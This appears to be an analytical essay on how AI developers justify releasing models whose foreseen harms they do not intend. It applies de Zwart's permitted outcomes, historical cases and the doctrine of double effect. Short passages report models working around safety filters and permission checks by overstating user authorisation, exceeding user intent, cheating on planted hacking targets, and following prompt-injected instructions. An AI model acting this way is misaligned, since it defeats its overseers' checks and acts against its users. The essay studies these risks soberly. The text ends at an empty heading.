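# How AI Developers Justify Releasing Models When They Foresee Harm They Do Not Intend

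## What counts as a foreseen but unintended harm?

AI developers often release a model after concluding, in writing, that it may contribute to some harm. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the general public on September 1, 2026. In the *System Card* (2026) published alongside it, the company considered whether people with basic scientific training could use the model to make a chemical or biological weapon. It listed its protections and wrote that "these mitigations make catastrophic risk in this category low, but still not negligible".

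A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, which are measures that prevent or limit harm. Anthropic released a model that it judged might contribute to a chemical attack, although it does not want one to happen. Doctors, generals and governments have made decisions like this since well before AI, and philosophers and social scientists have long argued about when such decisions are defensible.

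### Intention and foresight

A doctor who prescribes chemotherapy aims to shrink a tumour by using a drug that kills fast-dividing cells. The doctor knows the drug will probably make the patient vomit. That harm is foreseen but not intended, because the treatment would work just as well if the patient never felt sick.

Doctors once gave ipecac syrup to people who had swallowed poison so that they would vomit it up. The doctors intended the vomiting, however sorry they felt for the patient. The symptom is the same in both cases and about equally predictable, but only the ipecac treatment depends on it. A harm is intended if someone seeks it as a goal or as a means to one, and otherwise it is a side effect, regardless of whether they regret it.

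An unforeseen harm is one that nobody making the decision expected or thought a real possibility. In the late 1950s doctors prescribed thalidomide for morning sickness without knowing that it damaged unborn children. Better testing might have revealed the danger, so people can still be to blame for a harm they did not foresee. Because testing reveals harms in advance, a developer that tests thoroughly will have more foreseen harms to answer for than a careless competitor. It would be perverse to hold that against the thorough developer.

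Most of the harms described in system cards are side effects in this sense. Anthropic's plans would go at least as well if no customer ever asked Fable 5.1 for help with a weapon. Such cases can be compared to those covered by the principle of double effect, the view that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect that would be wrong to cause as an end or a means. They also fit what the social scientist Frank de Zwart calls permitted outcomes, which are consequences that someone anticipated and allowed but did not intend.

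### Four kinds of foreseen harm

The weapons example is a case of misuse, in which a user deliberately uses a model to do harm. Misuse is hard to prevent because many abilities are "dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge can help people develop vaccines or weapons. Anthropic has warned that sophisticated actors exploit this ambiguity to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. To test how much the new model could help such actors, the company had specialists plan catastrophic attacks using a version with its safeguards against harmful requests removed. The biology experts gave that version a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means that it saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means that it provides rare insights of the kind a world-leading specialist might offer. These scores measure how much the model can help with an attack, but not how many people will attempt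 one.

Harm can also reach people who use a model in good faith. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* model card lists hallucinations, which are confident false statements, among the model's known limitations. Somebody who asks about a drug dose may get a wrong answer and act on it. Other harms of ordinary use build up slowly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that used long conversations between the model and simulated users to look for bad responses on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. Astra did better than its predecessor on all three. Emotional reliance is a side effect if a company merely fails to prevent it, but it would be a means if the company counted on it to keep subscribers.

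A model can also misbehave by doing something that neither the user nor the developer asked for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported that the company's new models went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than the previous one had, though still rarely. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found the model behind Fable 5.1 working around safety filters and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task.

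Wider social effects fall on people who may never use the product. Anthropic's example is a model that could automate the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself, and so upset the global balance of power. The company judged that its September model had not reached this threshold, partly because it had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress. It reached the same conclusion about its next model, released in November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected to that conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. These effects are also hard to attribute to any one release, since each model adds a little to a trend that many companies drive.

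These kinds of harm overlap. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or an email, and a model that reads either one follows them, harming its user. The outsider is misusing the model, the victim is an ordinary user, and the model is doing something its user never wanted.

### Degrees of foresight

"Foreseen" harms range from the practically certain to the only imaginable. Much of the difference comes from scale, which OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, can illustrate.

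Before release, the company took past ChatGPT conversations, deleted the last reply in each, had the new model write a replacement, and graded the replacements automatically. From this it forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would break its harassment policy. The company had therefore identified a type of harm and estimated how often it would occur, although a policy breach is not itself an injury and other safeguards may catch some of these replies before anyone reads them.

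Write *p* for the chance that one turn goes wrong, here 0.000086, and *N* for the number of turns. The expected number of violations is *N* × *p*. If the turns are independent of one another, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose that each user exchanges ten turns with the model:

| Users | Turns | Expected violations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.00086 | 0.086% |
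| 100 | 1,000 | 0.086 | 8.2% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.86 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 8.6 | 99.98% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 860 | practically 100% |

Any one user can reasonably ignore the risk, but the developer cannot, because at a million users it should expect hundreds of violations, even though it does not know whom they will affect. Violations probably cluster in certain conversations, which lowers the figures in the last column somewhat but does not change the expected number. When OpenAI checked its forecasting method against real traffic for the older model, the typical error was a factor of 1.2. An error of that size would put the true rate at around 7 to 10 per 100,000, which would not affect the argument.

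A small percentage can also amount to many cases when a model is widely used. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and concluded that the rate was still low and met its safety bar. Over ten million turns, that increase would mean roughly 2,000 additional cases.

Sometimes a developer has measured a small probability of harm but cannot say whether the harm will occur in a particular case. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, tried 1,810 prompt injection attacks on GPT-6 Astra. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a given scenario would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a business faces one such attacker, the attack will probably fail. Across thousands of such businesses, at least one agent will almost certainly follow an attacker's instructions.

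A model that never misbehaves in testing may still misbehave in real use. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target outside the assigned task to see whether the model would cheat. Astra never mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 55.4% of the time. OpenAI cautioned that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a failure never appears in *n* independent trials, we can say with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand clean trials are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 30,000 failures in ten million uses. This calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and tests often do not.

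There may be no known rate for the most serious harms. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind described its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". The company still makes these estimates, mainly to decide which scenarios to prioritize.

Anthropic rates risk in words instead of numbers. In September it raised its rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that act against their developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low", saying that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it less certain. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that the expected harm from the flaws it has found is low. It considers separately the severe flaws it may have missed, which would affect all of a model's behaviour, and can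 argue only that they are very unlikely to exist.

Mowshowitz has called Anthropic's threshold judgements "ultimately a function of vibes", while granting that they mostly lead to good decisions. That description seems about right, and it means nobody can estimate the expected harm by multiplying a risk rated "low" by the number of users. A developer therefore has to defend taking a risk of unknown probability when the harm is a biological weapon, whereas for harassment it has to defend an expected number of cases.

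### The steps of a release decision

Developers usually test a model before releasing it, and outsiders do some of the testing, as they did with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026. According to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, SecureBio got access on October 26 and sent preliminary findings four days later. With OpenAI's external filters off, an early version of the model had rarely refused requests for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request, and SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13. Versions with the full set of production safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in one of several layers of protection. The preliminary findings made this previously unforeseen weakness a foreseen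 one about two and a half weeks before launch, which left OpenAI time to fix it.

The developer then compares the results with its safety framework, a written policy that sets out which safeguards each dangerous ability requires. OpenAI's framework has levels called High and Critical. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Critical for cybersecurity means, roughly, that with the right tools the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company can still release a model with such a rating, but it must add stronger safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering conversations as they happen, and monitoring for suspicious accounts. The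 risk that remains with these safeguards in place is called the residual risk.

Safeguards also have foreseen side effects. Anthropic said in its September card that its filters would continue to block some harmless requests, which hinders legitimate researchers.

At Google DeepMind, the Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026). Anthropic considers outside testers' findings when deciding whether to release a model. Companies normally publish the system card on launch day, as OpenAI did with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), though not always. Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro was already in public use but Google had still not published its card, a week after a spokesperson had called one "forthcoming".

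The developer also chooses who gets the model, which determines how much control the developer keeps. With open weights, anyone can download the model, run it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can never recall the copies. With general access, anyone can use the model, but it stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for abuse and tighten the filters later. With limited access, only users the developer has vetted can use the model.

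Developers can release the same model in more than one way. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to all, while Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards in fields such as biology, is available only to vetted people and organisations. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that a specialised OpenAI model completed 95% of a set of security researchers' requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard version of GPT-5.6. Developers also stage access over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a first release in June to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, with general availability planned for the following weeks.

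By the end of this process, the developer has an estimate of the harm, a set of safeguards and a named body that approved the release, but none of these is a reason to release the model. Anthropic could follow every step carefully and still face the risk it called "not negligible", and most of that risk would fall on people who had no part in the decision. What reasons could justify going ahead?

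## Why do organisations go ahead with harms they foresee?

Knowing why organisations go ahead with harms they foresee helps us judge which reasons could justify doing so. De Zwart examined why governments do this in a 2015 article. He thought social scientists had neglected the question for decades, partly because they confused "unintended" with "unanticipated".

### How foreseen harms dropped out of sight

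In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton published an article on why deliberate action has "unanticipated consequences". *Unintended by Design* (Parvin and Pollock, 2020) summarises his explanations. People may lack knowledge, or they may make a mistake, such as assuming that what worked last time will work again. They may also care so much about an immediate result that they never consider other consequences, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest".

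"Unanticipated" described precisely what Merton first had in mind. But in a later book, *Social Theory and Social Structure*, he used "unanticipated" and "unintended" as if they meant the same thing. By then he was interested in how customs can serve purposes that nobody has in mind. A Hopi rain dance may hold the community together even though it does not bring rain, and Merton thought this hidden benefit might explain why the dance survived. "Unintended" suited that argument because it refers to people's purposes. This style of explanation went out of fashion in the late 1970s, but people kept using "unintended". When de Zwart searched Google Scholar, he got 110,000 results for "unintended consequences" and 15,100 for "unanticipated consequences".

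The trouble is that a consequence can be unintended and fully expected. De Zwart set out the possibilities in a small table, which reappears in a later article, de Zwart and Pomorska (2019), in *EU External Action, Intention and Explanation*:

| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| **Anticipated** | A | B |
| **Unanticipated** | | D |

Cell A holds results that are both intended and foreseen, and cell D holds results that are neither. The bottom left cell is empty because nobody can intend a result that has never occurred to them. Cell B holds results that are foreseen but not intended, such as the chemotherapy patient's vomiting and most of the harms in a system card. Writers who use "unintended" to mean "unexpected" confuse B with D and overlook that somebody chose to go ahead despite foreseeing the harm.

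B contains de Zwart's permitted outcomes, which the planners foresaw and allowed but did not intend. An investigator should therefore ask why the planners went ahead, rather than why they failed to see the outcome coming, which is the natural question after a surprise.

### Missing girls and a war nobody stumbled into

The Chinese government introduced its one-child policy to slow population growth. Many families wanted a son, and some of those limited to one child made sure it was a boy. According to Brookings' *China's One Child Policy at 30*, the recorded sex ratio at birth rose from 108 boys for every 100 girls in 1980 to over 120 about three decades later, leaving an estimated 20 to 30 million surplus men.

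Officials had reason to expect this consequence of the policy. Scholars have often called it unintended, and de Zwart found that one of them had switched from "unintended" to "unanticipated" in the conclusion of a paper. But the demographer Tian Xueyuan recalls that in May 1980 he listed the sex ratio at birth as one of six demographic problems in a report meant for the Communist Party's Secretariat. He warned that parents who wanted a son to continue the family line might drown or desert their newborn daughters, and wrote that the law must prohibit this.

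De Zwart relies on Susan Greenhalgh's history of the policy to describe how officials responded to this knowledge. They told local party workers to teach that girls are worth as much as boys, and they barred scholars from discussing the sex ratio at all. The ban shows that officials were aware of the problem.

The policy explains only part of the imbalance, however. East Asia Forum reports about 119 boys per 100 girls in rural areas where couples could have a second child if the first was a girl, 115 in cities with a strict one-child limit, and 112 in areas with a two-child limit. Since even the two-child areas had far more boys than girls, the ratio would probably have been high under a looser policy too. The government therefore permitted an increase in a harm that also had other causes.

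De Zwart takes his example of the Vietnam War from Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the war as a US government analyst and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of it. Most Americans believed that their presidents had stumbled into Vietnam by small steps, each expected to bring the success that the last had not. Ellsberg called this the quagmire myth. In *Papers on the War*, Ellsberg (1972) used internal records to argue that the presidents had known roughly what to expect.

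In July 1965, George Ball, the under secretary of state, warned President Johnson in a memo that nobody could promise victory over the Viet Cong, however many foreign troops the United States sent (Ball, 1965, *Compromise Solution for South Vietnam*). He predicted that heavy casualties would start "a well-nigh irreversible process", which was more likely to end in humiliation than success (extract in Teaching American History, *A Compromise Solution for South Vietnam*). Most of Johnson's advisers wanted to expand the war, and Johnson did so within weeks.

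Ellsberg thought that a few rules could reproduce most of the big US decisions on Vietnam from 1950 to 1968. The most important was that a president must not lose South Vietnam to the communists before the next election. He should also avoid drastic steps, such as bombing the North or sending combat troops, unless he needs them to prevent that loss. In a crisis, he takes the smallest step that makes defeat unlikely over the next six months. The government's intelligence analysts kept predicting, correctly, that the other side would match each escalation and the stalemate would grow, an outcome no president wanted.

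In a later essay, *The Desperate Proposal Pattern*, Ellsberg (1999) added that leaders tend to see every outcome as either victory or defeat and will take almost any long-term risk to avoid defeat. By defeat, they usually mean their own humiliation or loss of office.

### Four reasons for going ahead

De Zwart ends his article with a short list of reasons why policymakers might permit a harm they foresee:

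- They think it is the lesser of two evils, because not acting would be worse.
- They are indifferent to it.
- They are gambling, in the hope that things will not turn out too badly.
- They have weighed it morally, for instance by applying the principle of double effect.

He says the answer depends on the case. These reasons explain decisions without justifying them. A historian who shows that a president gambled explains why he acted, but doesn't show that he was entitled to risk other people's lives. Even moral weighing only explains a decision, because people can weigh conscientiously and still get the answer wrong.

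When leaders defend a decision as the lesser evil, we need to ask who would suffer from each option, as the Vietnam War shows. If Ellsberg is right, a president could sincerely prefer a long war to a defeat before the election, because the defeat would hurt him politically. A conscript or a Vietnamese villager might well have ranked the two differently. People who say "we had no choice" have often ruled out some options because those options would have harmed their own interests.

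Indifference is harder to identify because hardly anyone admits to it. The closest example in de Zwart's article is a passage he quotes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson about the leaders of some African countries that stayed poor for half a century. On their account, these leaders understood economics but enriched themselves or bought political support in ways that harmed most of the population, because they could get away with it. The poverty was a side effect that did not bother them enough to change course.

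A gambler minds the harm but goes ahead because there is a decent chance of escaping it. This makes gambling easy to confuse with a careful decision under uncertainty. Every release of a new technology involves some risk, so it would be silly to call them all gambles in the pejorative sense. Hope distinguishes de Zwart's gambler, who counts on a good outcome without much reason to.

De Zwart wrote about governments, but AI developers are mostly companies. A government usually has some duty to deal with the problem its policy addresses, so its claim that doing nothing would be worse should be taken seriously. A company seldom has a duty to release a product, and it makes money by releasing one. The four reasons still apply to companies, but a company that claims release is the lesser evil has more to prove than a government does.

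### Who gains from calling a harm unforeseen

De Zwart argues that people keep describing harms as surprises, even when officials foresaw them, because the description suits nearly everybody. Analysts look perceptive when they uncover an effect that the government supposedly missed. They also look useful, because if ignorance caused the problem, the remedy is more research and better advice. Officials escape blame for a choice they would rather not discuss. Ellsberg noticed that presidents and their supporters found the quicksand story comforting because it implied that the presidents had only been unlucky.

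Parvin and Pollock apply the argument to people who design technology. They describe a conversation, a composite of several they have had, about a plan to manage a city's traffic from one control centre. A scholar points out that the system would allow mass surveillance and that one successful hack could disrupt the whole city. The plan's supporter replies that there are always unintended consequences and considers the matter closed, even though she has just told him what the consequences are. He adds that dealing with them is a matter for policy, and that the city must not fall behind other cities that are already installing the technology. Parvin and Pollock call this kind of reply the "angel trick", because the designer claims responsibility only for a narrow task, like an angel carrying out God's orders.

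Sometimes, though, people have not considered what harm their work might do. In *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer science researchers at North American universities, nine of whom had released a system to the public. The researchers generally thought it important to consider the side effects of their work, but they rarely did so. They had no established method for it, and academic life rewards fast progress and publication. This was a small sample of academics, and companies with large safety teams may behave differently. Still, the study is a useful check on de Zwart, whose work might lead a reader to see a knowing choice behind every bad outcome. Harms that these researchers never considered belong in D, even if an hour's thought would have revealed them.

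A developer that lists harms in a published system card can no longer easily claim that they came as a surprise, but it can still claim that it misjudged them.

### Accidents, trade-offs and underestimates

The 2019 article comments on a set of studies of European Union foreign policy. In it, de Zwart and Pomorska divide unintended effects again, according to whether the people responsible welcome them:

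| | Welcome | Unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Anticipated** | bonus | trade-off |
| **Unanticipated** | windfall | accident |

The EU's dealings with Libya and Turkey are a trade-off in this sense. The EU works with governments that have poor human rights records in order to control migration, and this endangers migrants. The EU does not aim to endanger them, but journalists and academics have pointed out the danger so often that it can hardly be surprised. De Zwart and Pomorska find an example of a bonus in the EU's migration agreements known as Mobility Partnerships. Through these, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, also learned about member states' policies on legal migration. This was not an official purpose of the agreements, but the Commission expected and welcomed it.

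These labels can help an investigator because people have an incentive to misapply them. Officials who enjoy a windfall may claim that they planned it, as Merton warned. Officials who made an unpopular trade-off may present it as an accident. De Zwart and Pomorska also identify two conditions that make trade-offs more likely. One is a strong attachment to core values, which can lead officials to accept almost any side effect of pursuing them. The other is urgency, the feeling that "we have to do something", which may come from a real crisis or from a lobby group.

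One of De Zwart and Pomorska's examples is hard to classify under their labels. During negotiations over a large trade agreement with the United States, the Commission met heavy public protest. They first report that the Commission had not expected the protest, although it could have. They later treat the same protest as a foreseen harm that the Commission risked because the rewards looked so great. Perhaps the Commission expected some protest but underestimated how much there would be, and their table has no category for that.

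Singh and Kotasthane (2017), in *Differentiating Unintended Consequences from Unanticipated Ones*, had already raised this difficulty about the 2015 table. They accept de Zwart's distinction, but object that he treats foresight as all or nothing. The planners of a new factory may foresee that it will pollute the air. They might reasonably accept a 0.5% rise in emissions, but a 75% rise could cancel out the factory's intended benefits. Singh and Kotasthane therefore keep the amount the planners expected in B and move any excess to D, along with the complete surprises.

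They also use the empty cell for benefits that turn out larger than planned. This seems less convincing, because the planners wanted that kind of benefit but were not counting on the extra amount, which looks more like a windfall.

Splitting the harm is the more valuable idea, and it fits the one-child policy well. In the warning he quotes from his 1980 report, Tian named the harm but did not estimate its size. He also did not foresee every way it would come about. He was worried about parents killing or abandoning newborns, and decades later he was writing about an illegal trade in blood tests that reveal the sex of a fetus. Officials who had read his report could truthfully say they had not expected such a large imbalance, but that is a weaker excuse than complete surprise, because they knew what to look for. They could have counted births each year and changed course as the imbalance grew.

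### Which reason was it? An invented case

Suppose a company builds a model that can copy anyone's voice from ten seconds of speech. It plans to sell the model to audiobook publishers and to patients who are losing their voices to illness. Its testers conclude that fraudsters will use the model to phone people and pose as relatives in trouble. They forecast about 500 successful frauds in the first year, with a plausible range of 100 to 5,000. The company releases the model to everyone.

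De Zwart gives no checklist for telling his four reasons apart. The signs suggested here are inferences from his list, and none of them can prove which reason applies.

If the company was choosing the lesser of two evils, its files should contain a comparison of alternatives from before the decision. Someone would have estimated how many frauds to expect if the company sold only to vetted customers, waited three months to build a check that the speaker had consented, or never released the model. The comparison should also show whom the alternatives would have harmed. Perhaps a delay would have left several thousand patients without a voice. If waiting would mainly have meant missing a sales target, the company was in much the same position as Ellsberg's presidents. If nobody compared the alternatives, a spokesperson's later claim that they were worse is hard to believe.

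Overruling a warning may be a sign of indifference, but managers have to overrule someone whenever their staff disagree. Leaving a warning unanswered is a better sign. Suppose a tester wrote that the consent check would cost $20,000 and prevent half the frauds, but nobody replied, and the company assigned no one to read fraud reports after launch. An organisation that minded the harm would probably have done at least one of these things, since neither replying nor assigning a reader would have cost much. A manager who replied that the check would lock out patients who can no longer speak clearly would not have been indifferent, even if they were wrong.

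Skipped tests suggest that the company was gambling. Its forecast ranged from 100 to 5,000 frauds, and another month of testing might have narrowed that range. If it cancelled the testing because the launch date was already fixed, it chose to find out by experimenting on the public. A plan that used 500 throughout and never mentioned 5,000 would also suggest a gamble. If 4,000 frauds then took place, the company might say that it had foreseen fraud but not on this scale, yet 4,000 was within its forecast. With 50,000 frauds, it could fairly claim to have underestimated the harm, and its response would then need to be judged by how soon it noticed and what it did.

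The best evidence that a company weighed the harm morally would be a limit it set before seeing any results. For example, it might have written that it would not release the model if it expected more than 1,000 frauds a year, and would withdraw it if reports passed that number. It would also have recorded who stood to benefit, who stood to lose their savings, and why it thought it fair to put those people at risk. The dates on these documents matter because a manager who already knows the forecast can pick a limit to fit it. A company could do all this honestly and still set its limit far too high.

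Real files would probably show a mixture of reasons. The testers may have agonised over the frauds while the sales director ignored them and the chief executive hoped for the best, so no single reason would explain what the company did. De Zwart and Pomorska doubt that documents can settle such questions on their own, because decision-makers seldom write down their hopes and fears in files that outsiders can read. They recommend interviewing the people involved at length and observing them closely. AI developers publish unusually detailed accounts of what they expected, but they write them for the public, after deciding to release. An investigator would learn more from the messages that staff sent each other in the week before that decision.

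## When does the principle of double effect permit a foreseen harm?

De Zwart gave the principle of double effect as an example of how officials might weigh a harm morally. Catholic theologians developed it to settle hard cases about killing, and secular philosophers now apply it to war, medicine and occasionally business. A developer that does not want anyone to build a weapon with its model has met one of the principle's four conditions, to which many philosophers would add a fifth.

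### Killing in self-defence

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas argued that a private person may kill an attacker to save his own life, which Augustine had denied nearly nine centuries earlier. In *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, an article of the *Summa Theologica*, Aquinas reasoned that one act can have two effects, "only one of which is intended". The defender intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". But a defender who uses more force than he needs acts wrongly, even if his intention is good. In the next article, on accidental killing, Aquinas added that someone who causes a death while doing something lawful is guilty only if he failed to take due care.

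Scholars disagree about what Aquinas meant by "intend". If the word covered only a person's final goal, he allowed the defender to choose the attacker's death as a means of surviving, which the modern principle forbids. The Jesuit scholar Vicente Alonso defended that reading in 1937. Joseph Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), replied that Aquinas also wrote of soldiers and officers "intending" to kill for the common good, where the killing is plainly a means.

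Later theologians were clearer. Early in the sixteenth century, Cardinal Cajetan wrote that people intend both their ends and their means. He gave the example of a doctor who intends to restore a patient's health with a medicine that also weakens him. The weakness is a side effect, like the chemotherapy patient's vomiting. In the 1640s, a Spanish Carmelite, one of a group of authors known as the Salmanticenses, treated the idea as a general principle. The French Jesuit Jean-Pierre Gury put it into its modern form in a textbook first published in 1850.

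### The four conditions

In Mangan's version, a person may do something that they expect to have both a good and a bad effect if all of these are true:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

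"Permitting" is a slightly misleading word here, because it includes harms that people cause with their own hands.

The requirement that the act be acceptable in itself rules out acts that are wrong whatever their results. The principle provides no way to identify those acts, so that question is left to the rest of ethics.

Philosophers usually explain the conditions on intention with two bombers. A tactical bomber destroys a weapons factory, knowing that the blast will kill people who live nearby. A terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's morale. Both want to end the war sooner, and both may regret the deaths. Killing civilians is not the terror bomber's ultimate goal, but it is his means of achieving it. If every civilian fled the night before, his raid would be pointless, while the tactical bomber's raid would still destroy the factory. According to the Stanford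 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the view that only the tactical bomber acts permissibly is widely shared.

The principle of double effect permits a foreseen harm only if there is a proportionately serious reason for allowing it, even when the harm is unintended. The tactical bomber, who foresees civilian deaths but does not intend them, still needs such a reason. The encyclopedia gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor intends only to relieve the pain and foresees the death, but relieving that pain is not a serious enough reason to cause a death.

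The theologians known as the Salmanticenses held that the reason for allowing a foreseen harm must be weightier when the harm is greater, more certain, or more closely connected to the act, or when there will be fewer ways to prevent it once the act is done. Gury added that the reason must also be weightier when the person has less right to perform the act. Mangan warned that these criteria are not a formula and that experts often reach opposite conclusions about the same case.

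### Accepting costs to reduce the harm

In 1977 the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that these conditions demand too little of soldiers. If a factory is important enough, a pilot can satisfy all four while bombing it from so high that half his bombs miss and hit houses. Walzer thought that soldiers must also try to reduce the harm they foresee, even at some risk to themselves. One of his examples was the Free French pilots who bombed targets in occupied France during the Second World War. They flew low to aim better and spare civilians, although this exposed them to more anti-aircraft fire.

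Earlier writers held views similar to Walzer's. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* states that someone who could achieve the good effect without the bad one should do so. Gury held that people must prevent harm to their neighbours when they can do so without a proportionately serious loss to themselves. But Gury mentions the loss mainly as an excuse for not preventing harm, whereas Walzer expects soldiers to bear some loss because they put the civilians in danger. Walzer accepts that there is a limit to the risk soldiers must take but offers no rule for finding it.

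Whether double effect permits a foreseen harm can change as better options appear. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on double effect gives the example of pain relief for dying patients. Even if a dose that risked hastening death was once justifiable because nothing else worked, it would not be justifiable now that doctors can control pain without that risk. Similarly, if a filter that blocks most weapons questions becomes cheap next year, an AI developer will find it harder to defend releasing a model without it, even if the model and the danger have not changed.

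Specialists in palliative care agree that opioids rarely hasten death when doctors give them properly. Believing otherwise may have led doctors to leave dying people in pain. When developers restrict a model because of a danger they have not tested for, they should remember that mistakenly expecting harm can also hurt people.

The standard philosophical example of the bomber omits some of soldiers' duties, including the duty to warn civilians. The rules of customary humanitarian law published by the International Committee of the Red Cross require attackers to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. A bomber could meet Mangan's four conditions and still break this rule.

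### A general-purpose model

How does the release of a model such as Claude Fable 5.1 look under these conditions?

The principle requires that the act not be wrong in itself. Releasing a general-purpose model meets this condition because it offers people a tool for writing, programming and research, whereas releasing a model that a company had built to help stalkers find their victims would not.

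The developer also does not intend the attacks it fears, and in most cases the harm is not a means to its goal. This is true even of dual-use abilities, though perhaps less obviously. The same knowledge can help people make a vaccine or a weapon, but the developer's plan needs only the vaccine. Another person must also choose to make the weapon before it can cause harm. An exception is a company that releases a model early to learn from what goes wrong, because its plan depends at least partly on something going wrong.

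These conditions therefore rule out very little. A cigarette company does not want its customers to get cancer, and it would sell more cigarettes if they were harmless, because its customers would live longer. Lung cancer is therefore a side effect in the sense that matters to the principle. If selling cigarettes is wrong because of the cancer, it must be because the reason for selling them is not good enough or because the company does too little to reduce the harm. Most harms in a system card are also side effects, so if they make releasing the model wrong, it must be for one of the same two reasons.

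Proportionality is much harder to satisfy. The Salmanticenses' considerations conflict when applied to a model. Some harassment is practically certain, but each case is usually minor. A chemical attack is unlikely and several steps removed from the release, but it could kill thousands. Their point about prevention counts heavily against open weights, because a developer that can never recall its model needs a stronger reason to release it.

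The benefit weighed against the risk also has to come from this particular release. If scientists already have last month's model, the benefit is only what the new one adds, not everything AI does for science. The developer's revenue is a benefit too, but it is hard to see how it could count for much against a stranger's life.

Developers have the most room to do well or badly on Walzer's demand. Filters cost money to build and annoy paying customers, vetting users takes staff, and delay lets competitors get ahead. Developers do accept some of these burdens. But some safeguards mainly burden others, such as legitimate researchers blocked by a filter, and some burden almost no one. SecureBio's findings led OpenAI to correct a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra before launch. If the correction fitted into a schedule OpenAI had already set, it was sensible but required little sacrifice. A postponed launch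 would be better evidence that a company meets Walzer's standard. Asking a company to risk a quarter's revenue does not seem excessive, since Walzer asked pilots to risk being shot down.

None of the conditions explicitly requires consent. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation puts the person she is trying to save at risk, and that person can refuse. Someone who dies in an attack planned with a model's help may never have used the model or heard of its developer. According to the Stanford entry, a patient's consent does not fit naturally under proportionality, because consent is not a matter of weighing benefits against harms. A developer could weigh them correctly without asking anyone who bears the risk.

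### Drugs, cars and informed buyers

Business ethicists disagree about which benefits can justify selling a dangerous product. Manuel Velasquez and F. Neil Brady concluded that, under double effect, a pharmaceutical company may sell a drug with potentially fatal side effects only if the drug also saves lives. Lawrence Masek, in *The Doctrine of Double Effect, Deadly Drugs, and Business Ethics* (2000), objected that this rule would also forbid selling cars and alcohol. He argued that free markets are often the best way to compare a product's good and bad effects.

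This argument has some merit. Suppose a painkiller kills one user in a million. A woman with severe arthritis who knows this and buys it has judged that the relief is worth the risk, and she knows far more about her pain than an executive does. If ten thousand people in her position refuse to buy it, the company has evidence that the relief is not worth the risk to them.

But the comparison works only if buyers understand the risk and are the ones who bear it. A drinker accepts the risk to his own liver, but the pedestrian he hits while driving home did not accept any risk. Similarly, a customer who knows that a chatbot sometimes invents facts can decide whether it is still worth having. A man who loses his savings to a scammer using a cloned voice did not buy the product, and its price does not reflect his loss. Masek's argument therefore helps somewhat with harm to users but hardly at all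 with misuse.

When the people harmed have given informed consent, it is unclear what double effect adds to the justification. A tattooist intentionally pierces a customer's skin as a means of making the tattoo, and does nothing wrong because the customer consented. If informed consent can justify an intended injury, it can presumably justify a side effect without the principle.

### When the harm earns money

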